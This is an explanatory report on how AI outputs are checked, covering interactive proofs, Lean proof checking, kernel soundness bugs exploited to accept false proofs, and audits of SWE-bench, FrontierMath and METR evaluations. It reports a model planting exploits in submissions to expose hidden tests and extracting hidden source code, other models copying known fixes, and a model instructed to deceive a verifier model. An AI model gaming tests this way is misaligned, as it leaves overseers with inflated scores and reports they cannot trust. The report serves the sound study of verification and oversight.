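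A test suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them, and someone has to identify and exclude them. The suite also has to run again for every mutant, which takes a lot of computing time for a large program.

A high mutation score doesn't show that the oracle is right. If the payment server ties keys to the session and the tests require this, the tests could detect every change to the server while the server itself still passes. Suites can also differ in ways the score doesn't show. In Sion and April's experiment, the median mutation score was 95.2% for the generator's tests and 96.6% for those of the verifier from another provider, but each detected only 85.1% of the planted faults. The faults involved subtle interactions between rules, which small mechanical edits may rarely reproduce.

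Mutation can also test the cases used to judge a verifier. Yin and colleagues weakened or removed single checks in their reference verifiers, 1,410 times in all, and confirmed that at least one case then received a different verdict. This method can expose missing cases but not unnecessary checks. To find unnecessary checks, they suggest changing a detail of a solution that the task leaves open, such as which file a repair edits, and confirming that the verifier still accepts the solution. They have not yet tested how well this works.

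## What a formal proof guarantees and what the specification leaves open

A verifier's measured miss rate can change when the generator it checks changes. Formal methods aim instead to limit false acceptance for every possible generator, including one built to deceive the verifier. With such a limit, a developer doesn't need to know whether the generator and the verifier tend to err on the same cases.

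A checker is sound with error δ if it accepts any given wrong output with probability at most δ, however the generator produced it. It is complete with error γ if it accepts any given right output with probability at least 1 − γ, as long as the generator does what the check requires. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that rejects everything has a δ of zero, as do the verifiers in *VerifierBench* that rejected every solution.

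Soundness limits the miss rate on each wrong output, while a measured miss rate is an average over many outputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two checkers both miss a share E[t²] of the errors, where t is the chance of missing the error in a given wrong output. If t never exceeds δ, that share can't exceed δ², however much t varies. If the checker makes fresh random choices on each run, the probability that k runs all miss an error is at most δᵏ.

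### Checking an answer without trusting the program

In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checkers. A program checker tests whether another program's output on a given input is correct, and it may run that program on other inputs to do so.

One example is a program that decides whether two networks have the same structure, meaning that relabelling the computers in one can turn it into the other. No known method is guaranteed to be fast on every pair of large networks. If the program answers "same", the checker can ask it further questions to obtain a relabelling, then compare the connections one by one. An answer of "different" is harder to check because there is no relabelling to inspect.

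Suppose one network is a ring of six computers and the other is two separate triangles. Every computer has two connections in both, but the structures differ. To check a program that answers "different", the checker repeats four steps:

1. It chooses one of the two networks by a coin toss that the program can't see.
2. It relabels the computers in that network at random.
3. It asks the program whether the result has the same structure as the ring.
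4. It rejects the original answer unless the program says yes for the ring and no for the triangles.

A correct program always passes. Suppose both networks are rings that differ only in their labels, and the program wrongly calls them different. Whichever network the coin toss selects, the program receives a randomly labelled ring, so its reply matches the toss only half the time. After 20 rounds, its chance of passing is below one in a million.

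This limit comes from the hidden coin toss, so it holds even if the same model wrote both the program and the checker, as long as the checker is correct. But the checker can reject a right answer if the program is unreliable on the relabelled networks.

Interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the same decade, extend this idea to a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover claims a statement is true, and a much weaker verifier asks questions, often chosen at random, before accepting or rejecting the claim. The prover can remember earlier questions and adapt its answers. Soundness must hold against every prover strategy, while completeness is required only when the prover is honest. The network test meets the soundness requirement because no strategy helps a prover guess a coin toss it can't see.

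### A person questioning a language model

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the theory to a person who questions a model about a claim. In the paper's main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, then repeatedly picks one at random and compares the model's answer with the original records.

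Their guarantees depend on three numbers for each check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly, whatever has happened earlier in the conversation.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

The evidence for the claim starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by

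1 / (1 − c(1 − q))

The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ and rejects it if any check fails or the allotted rounds run out first. Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim is accepted with probability at most δ, whatever the model's strategy. If the evidence can reach 1/δ within the allotted rounds, a true claim from an honest model is accepted with probability at least the product of a × c over the required rounds. Neither result assumes that the rounds are independent.

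This is practical only if the checks are strong. If a schedule has 100 requirements and one conflict, a random check finds the conflict 1% of the time. With c at 0.9 and δ at 0.05, the organiser would need 332 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss the conflict at most 1% of the time, under the same assumption about human error. In either case, a correct schedule would probably fail if the organiser's mistakes led to rejections.

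Random checks work better when each one has a good chance of exposing any error. To check whether C is the product of two large matrices A and B, a person can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C fails at least half the time. In one example, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks limit false acceptance to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for a person who multiplies the matrices directly. They assumed the human error rates and have not tested the method with people.

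They did run tests in which one model questioned another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and instructions to defend a wrong answer to each. Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't told about these instructions, could question it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). In a second set of runs, Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%) in these runs, but the increase could be due to chance.

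Neither rate estimates δ. Haiku chose its own questions, with no known chance of exposing an error, and another strategy might have fooled it more often. Haiku also accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes more often than its deliberate ones. In ordinary runs on the same questions, it accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong first answers (14.9%) and 101 of its 151 right ones. The questions Sonnet gets wrong are probably harder than average, which would make its mistakes harder to catch. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of wrong first answers and 25.0% of right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right.

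### From a statement to a verdict

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a program checks the logical steps and determines whether the proof is accepted. Suppose a program called `double` takes a whole number n and returns n + n, and a developer wants to prove that the result is always even.

1. The developer defines `double` in Lean's language and writes the statement: for every n, there is a whole number m such that `double`(n) = 2m.
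2. A person or a model writes a proof. Here it chooses m = n and shows that n + n = 2n. In practice, the writer often gives short commands that Lean expands into a full proof.
3. The kernel, a small program inside Lean, checks every step of the full proof against the rules of the logic.
4. The kernel accepts the proof if every step is valid and otherwise rejects it.

An accepted proof covers every value of n, which no finite set of tests could do. A correct kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it or what errors that writer tends to make.

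### What a checked proof depends on

The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), exploiting that bug required running code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that might be fraudulent.

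The other bug did affect comparator. Ramana Kumar used the bug, with AI assistance, to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Kumar published the disproof on 25 July. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July. The developers had a fix within an hour, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

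Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs (Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). Nanoda did not have the same bug, but according to Lean's notes on the fix (2026), Kumar had exploited an unrelated one in it at the same time.

Even if the two checkers have almost never failed together on ordinary proofs, someone may still find a proof that fools both. Statistical independence concerns cases drawn at random, but someone looking for such a proof can choose the case. One bug in each checker may be enough, even if the bugs are unrelated.

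A second checker still makes deception harder. Some of the kernel bugs listed in a later Lean release affected comparator only when it was run without an external checker such as nanoda. Lean's slides from June 2026 list separate kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean, and note that disagreements between them can expose bugs that no single kernel would catch alone.

A proof may also rely on axioms, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a bug in a function that extracts part of a string, and the kernel worked as intended. A list of the proof's axioms reveals the problem, because it includes one that makes Lean trust its compiler. With that axiom, an error in compiled code can make a false statement provable. A reviewer therefore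 has to check which axioms a proof uses, as well as whether the kernel accepted it.

Proved code also runs on software that nobody has proved correct. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, which bumbledraven shared in April 2026, describes two bugs that a verified program's proof did not cover. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification did not rule out. The other was a memory error in Lean's C++ runtime, the code that runs Lean programs.

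### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even with a perfect kernel and no extra axioms, a proof establishes only the formal statement. In the payment case, the specification ties each idempotency key to the user. A faithful translation would be:

For all requests r₁ and r₂, if user(r₁) = user(r₂) and key(r₁) = key(r₂), the server charges at most once for the two.

A model that misreads the rule might write:

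For all requests r₁ and r₂, if session(r₁) = session(r₂) and key(r₁) = key(r₂), the server charges at most once for the two.

The faulty server satisfies the session version, so a model could write a correct proof that it does. The kernel would accept the proof even though the server would still charge some customers twice.

A statement can also be faithful but too weak. The theorem about `double` is true, but it would also be true of a program that always returned zero, because zero is even. Someone who saw only that the proof passed might believe that the program doubled numbers.

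Mathematicians face the same problem. Adams writes in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that formalisations can contain errors and that there was no accepted process for checking them. Adams proposes independent audits and uses Flyspeck, the formal proof of a sphere-packing conjecture, as a case study. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026) separates translating a statement from finding its proof, since a proof assistant can't guarantee that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

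### How well models write formal statements

Models have been worse at writing specifications than at writing code. In *VERINA*, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks but sound and complete specifications for 52.3%. o3 is from 2025, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task. An agent receives a Python program with a short description and tests. It must write a Lean version of the program, decide which theorems would show that the program is correct, and prove them. Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 produced files that passed Lean's basic checks on every task. But their theorems scored at most 0.105 out of 1 for coverage of the reference theorems, and no agent in the study scored above 0.156.

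A Lean file can pass the basic checks without proving its theorems, because Lean lets a writer put the placeholder `sorry` where a proof should be. The VeriBench launch page shows a file for an addition program. The file compiles, passes a few tests and has named theorems, but it uses `sorry` in place of proofs for its main claims. Miranda and colleagues therefore combine three scores: whether the file passes Lean's checks, whether its theorems have complete proofs, and how much of the reference they cover. They multiply the scores and take the cube root, so a very low score on one part can't be offset by the others. Codex's combined score was 0.29 and Claude Code's was 0.22.

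The coverage figures are approximate because a language model did the scoring. After calibration, its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with those of five human raters, but the rank correlation was only about 0.32. The reference theorems, which a model drafted and a person reviewed, are also imperfect. Some have incomplete proofs, and an agent may state a useful theorem that the reference lacks. Even so, coverage is low enough to suggest that choosing what to prove is a serious obstacle. Miranda and colleagues consider it at least as severe as finding proofs.

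*VeriEquivBench*, which presents a benchmark of 2,389 problems, identifies evaluating specifications as the main bottleneck in generating code with proofs. Comparing each specification with a reference requires experts, and the reference may be unreliable.

Translation can also make a verifier less accurate. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using language models to check whether plans would reach their goals. In the formal version, a language model translated each plan into a set of states and permitted transitions, and the goal into temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. For example, F(goal) means that the goal eventually becomes true. A separate program, the model checker, then searched for a way the plan could violate the translated goal. In the direct version, the language model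 judged whether the plan was valid without translating it.

| Model | Method | Share of accepted plans that were valid | Share of valid plans accepted | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Formal | 99.44% | 93.34% | 6.87% |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 99.65% | 99.65% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Formal | 59.19% | 45.54% | 34.61% |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 97.00% | 67.99% | 0% |

Direct judgment was better for both models, even though the first two percentages leave out plans without a usable verdict, which favours the formal version. The formal version took GPT-5 about three times as long. Several of GPT-5's translations passed the model checker without fully capturing the plan's intent. The model checker can check the translation it receives exactly, but the same language model translated both the plan and the goal, so one misreading could affect both. GPT-5 and GPT-4o are no longer current, and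 newer models may translate more faithfully.

### Verifying an agent's workflow

Formal methods can also check an agent's workflow, the written plan of steps it will follow. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a three-layer system that uses Lean.

| Layer | What it checks | Example of a fault | What the result relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Whether the steps connect and each has the variables it needs | A step reads a variable that no earlier step wrote | The written workflow |
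| Meaning | Whether earlier steps establish what each later step requires | A step uses a data field that no earlier step is meant to create | Conditions that a model wrote, and an assumption about what models can do |
| Execution | Whether the conditions held in a recorded run | A step returned data in the wrong format | Lean or other programs where possible, and otherwise a model's judgment |

The structural checks don't depend on a model's judgment once somebody has written the workflow. In the second layer, a model reads each step's instructions and writes preconditions, which must hold before the step, and postconditions, which should hold after it. Lean then checks that each step's preconditions follow from what came before.

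The check of meaning assumes that a model can meet a step's postconditions whenever the preconditions hold. For a step such as "find the fault and repair it", this assumes away most of the difficulty. A proof in this layer therefore shows that the plan is coherent, but not that running it will succeed.

The third layer checks whether the assumption held in a particular run. Lean can check a condition such as whether the output matches a required format, and a Python program can check whether a web address works. For conditions stated only in ordinary language, the system uses a language model. The same misreading can therefore occur both when a model writes a condition and when a model judges whether the run met it.

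Wang and colleagues tested five models on 50 hard code-repair problems and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed verification outperformed those that failed by an average of 14.8% on code repair and 9.1% on the questions, so the check is useful for screening out badly designed workflows. Revising the verified workflows after a run improved code repair by another 7.5%, but the revisions could draw on test results from the same problems, so that gain doesn't come from formal verification alone.

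### Proofs that start from recorded evidence

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes EG-VAR, a system that uses Lean to check answers about data. For example, someone might ask which US state in a table has the highest rate of HIV infection.

1. A model translates the question into a formal goal.
2. A tool searches the table. The surrounding program records the query and its result, and adds the result to the proof file as an axiom. The model can request a search but can't write such an axiom itself.
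3. A rule prepared for that table connects the stored data to a claim about the world. It might state that if "alabama" is in the "state" column of the row with the highest rate, then Alabama has the highest rate.
4. The model proposes an answer and a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the system marks the answer as verified. If the model can't find an acceptable proof, the system abstains.

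Ren proves that every verified answer traces back to a recorded tool call, and that the kernel has accepted every step from the evidence to the answer. The agent can't write the evidence, just as it can't write the fields that Rhodes recommends. EG-VAR also prevents the model from drawing a conclusion that the evidence and the rules don't support.

With formal goals prepared in advance, EG-VAR answered all 120 test questions correctly, while the same model with the same tools answered 114 correctly. Ren also altered tables to contradict what models had learned in training, such as by giving Italy's annual output as $50. Sonnet 4.6 with tools followed the altered table on 16 of 20 questions with extreme changes and 18 of 20 with subtle ones, while EG-VAR followed it on all 40. But the smaller Haiku 4.5 with tools also followed the table on all 40, so some models may not need the proof system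 to follow a source.

When a model also translated the questions, the system answered 84.2% correctly with Sonnet and 87.5% with Opus. Translation errors accounted for 3.3% of questions with Sonnet and 1.7% with Opus. The other failures included ambiguous questions, errors in the benchmark and cases where the system gave no answer. The kernel can't catch a translation error, because a proof about the wrong question can still be valid. Ren's theorems explicitly don't cover translation errors.

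They also assume that the rules for each table are right. Models proposed and criticised these rules, with some human supervision. Preparing a rule once for many questions saves work, but a wrong rule could produce wrong answers to all of them, each with a valid proof. The rule would be a common cause of failure, like the faulty connector in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model. A model-based process had also selected the test questions as unambiguous, so translation errors may be more common in ordinary use.

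### Who translates the requirement

A claim can be formalised if somebody can define its terms and state exactly what would make it true. Examples include claims about conflicts in a schedule, the largest number in a column and the number of charges per idempotency key. Claims about software in production also need formal assumptions about networks, hardware and outside services, and the proof holds only where those assumptions are true. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgments from their framework because such tasks have no usable truth condition.

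Many requirements are only partly formal. A proof of compliance with the consent rule that Rhodes discusses, for example, could cover the signed record but not whether the customer understood the terms.

For the part of the specification that can be formalised, a verifier's independence matters during translation. If the generator writes both the payment server and the formal statement from its own misreading, the kernel will accept the proof. A second translator could write another statement from the specification alone, and a developer could try to prove the two equivalent in Lean. If one translator wrote "user" and the other wrote "session", the equivalence proof would fail, because one user can make requests in two sessions. But if both mistakenly wrote "session", it would succeed and the error would go unnoticed.

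Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to these translators too. If a few requirements are much easier to misread than the rest, two translators who never communicate will still share a misreading more often than they would if their errors were independent.

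## What audits and deployed systems show

Audits and deployment reports describe checks that developers relied on in real work, with faults that nobody planted. But they have no control groups, and most come from organisations that either built the check or have their own models scored by it.

### Coding tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench takes each task from a bug report in an open-source Python project. An agent receives the report and the code from before the project's developers fixed the bug, then writes its own fix. The fix must pass tests that the agent neither wrote nor saw. These tests run as code and come from the pull request in which the developers fixed the bug.

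OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how the company worked with the SWE-bench team in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 remained. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 of those 500 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every one they flagged. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems.

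In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the `get_annotation` case. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. For example, one pull request fixed three bugs in `nthroot_mod`, a function for modular arithmetic. The task description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three, so a program that did exactly what the description said would fail. The model-written verifiers in *VerifierBench* similarly treated a detail of one solution as a requirement.

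The flawed problems make up at least 16% of all 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. The audit also gives little information about tests that accept wrong programs, because models would tend to pass problems with such tests.

Some passes were also suspicious, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. The tests were hidden, but the model had learned about the solution in training, so it knew to include the parameter.

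OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents built on OpenAI's Codex then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the set. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before reading the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set is broken.

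Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither could find any fault the filter missed in the other 445. The engineers named tests that accept incomplete repairs as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

Models can still pass broken tasks. The best model had passed 80.3% of the public set, or 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests can explain at most about 69 of those passes. In the rest, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

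### Wrong answer keys in mathematics

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, uses a program to compare each submitted answer with a stored one. The comparison is exact, but people wrote the problems and supplied the answers. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one in 20.

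The later audit found far more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the set, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The two audits' error rates are not strictly comparable, because the set had changed since 2024 and the reviews may have counted different kinds of error. Still, the gap suggests that a second expert often overlooks what the first one overlooked, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict if some errors are hard for every reader to see.

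Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected set, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The old errors therefore probably caused more false rejections than false acceptances, although removing 12 problems may also have raised scores.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two earlier corrections. In one, a faulty grader had affected the scores on a problem that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved. In the other, a public problem was worded incorrectly, and several models had found the right answer to the problem as written, 281718171540. When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, they may share an error, or the key may be wrong. Independent models are very unlikely to reach the same twelve-digit number by chance, so such agreement is a reason to recheck the problem.

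Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a newer set of 68 open problems with no stored answers. Lean checks the proofs, but AI translated 18 of the statements into Lean, and Epoch warns that those translations may contain errors.

### One set of runs, three results

The research organisation METR measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

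The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead. Every row uses the same runs. A test can establish that an output meets its conditions, but whether the agent was allowed to produce it that way is a separate judgment. Even the lowest estimate depends on that judgment, because any cheating that METR failed to detect would still count as success. Discarding the attempts doesn't avoid the problem, since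 it leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. In place of the failed measurement, it relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood this review to be about confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

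### Separate agents with one contract

In the coding system that Sengupta and colleagues deployed, the generator and tester run as separate jobs in separate queues and share no conversation history. The researchers still call this "not formal independence", partly because both agents depend on the same contract being complete.

Their May 2026 report covers three to four weeks of use, during which the system built 17 features and 18 test suites for them. It caught five faults before the code was merged, including a missing field in a Slack notification. This is some evidence that the process is useful, but the detection rate can't be calculated without a count of all the faults.

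The two payment errors described earlier show how a shared contract can defeat this separation. The contract required the generator to take the amount due from a single stored total and not recompute it from other fields. The generator's code counted only the deposits in its table of payments through Stripe, the card processor. Because the contract didn't mention other deposits, the tests did not check whether the code counted them.

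The system handles test failures more carefully than a benchmark that counts each one against the program. An arbiter decides whether the cause is a bug, a gap or an ambiguity in the contract, or a fault in the test environment, and people settle the cases it cannot resolve. The researchers also added a second pass over each contract to remove requirements nobody asked for, because later agents treated them as mandatory. But the arbiter examines only failures, so the payment errors, which had passed every test, never reached it.

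### A valid fingerprint of half a page

An authentic record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report measurements from Certisyn, a verification infrastructure company. Certisyn's instrument read the contents of 3,413 public web addresses in 4,734 observations and computed a digest, or fingerprint, of each reading.

Certisyn excluded 82 addresses because the instrument might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most the instrument would accept. In the other eight, the compressed data stopped at that limit, and the reading exceeded it after decompression. Each digest was correct for the part the instrument had read, so signing it or having an outside witness hold a copy would not have revealed the missing part. The declared-scope rule addresses this by requiring the record to state whether the reading finished.

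Comparing the length of each reading with the instrument's limit exposed the truncation, but length is a poor check for other errors. Of 298 pages whose digest changed between readings, 294 kept the same number of bytes, so checking length alone would have missed 98.7% of those changes. The length check is still needed alongside the digest, because the digest does not expose truncation.

### Who found the faults

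In each case, the check worked as written, and the fault appeared only when somebody compared its result with something the check did not use.

| Check | What it missed | What exposed the fault | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests with unstated requirements | A strong model's repeated failures, followed by expert review | OpenAI, which helped create the set |
| SWE-bench Pro | Unstated requirements and weak tests | Models' attempts, read beside the task and its tests | OpenAI and outsiders |
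| FrontierMath | Faulty problems and graders | An AI-assisted review, then a human one | Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark |
| METR's software tasks | Forbidden ways of passing | METR's rules about permitted methods | METR |
| Tests of the payment contract | Deposits and discounts | The business's real billing rules | The company that built the system |
| Digests of web pages | Missing parts of pages | The instrument's size limit | The company that ran the instrument |

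Most of those who found these faults had built or run the check themselves, so the discoveries did not require organisational independence. Independence may still affect which faults an organisation looks for. OpenAI had a reason to look for tests that rejected correct programs, because such tests lowered its own models' scores. But it had little to gain from admitting that it had helped create one flawed benchmark and then recommended another.

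Outsiders also found faults but depended on the benchmarks' maintainers to fix them. A response to the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole benchmark that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor had raised the problem with the maintainers but got no answer. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that FrontierMath's first public sample problem contained a meaningless formula. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the mistake, and Epoch's version now has the correct formula.

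That reader could find the mistake because the problem was public. Most FrontierMath problems are private, which helps keep them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking them. Anyone can inspect SWE-bench's tasks, but any developer can also train a model on them. A benchmark's owner could give a few outside auditors private access, but such access can create a conflict of interest. OpenAI, for example, paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, while its own models compete on the benchmark.

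False acceptances are harder to find than false rejections. When a strong model keeps failing a task, its developer has a reason to inspect the tests, but a pass rarely prompts anyone to look again. OpenAI's first audit started from failures, and so does the arbiter in the payment system. The many false rejections in these audits therefore don't show that false acceptances are rare. To estimate how common they are, an auditor would have to randomly sample outputs that passed and compare them with evidence the original check did not use.
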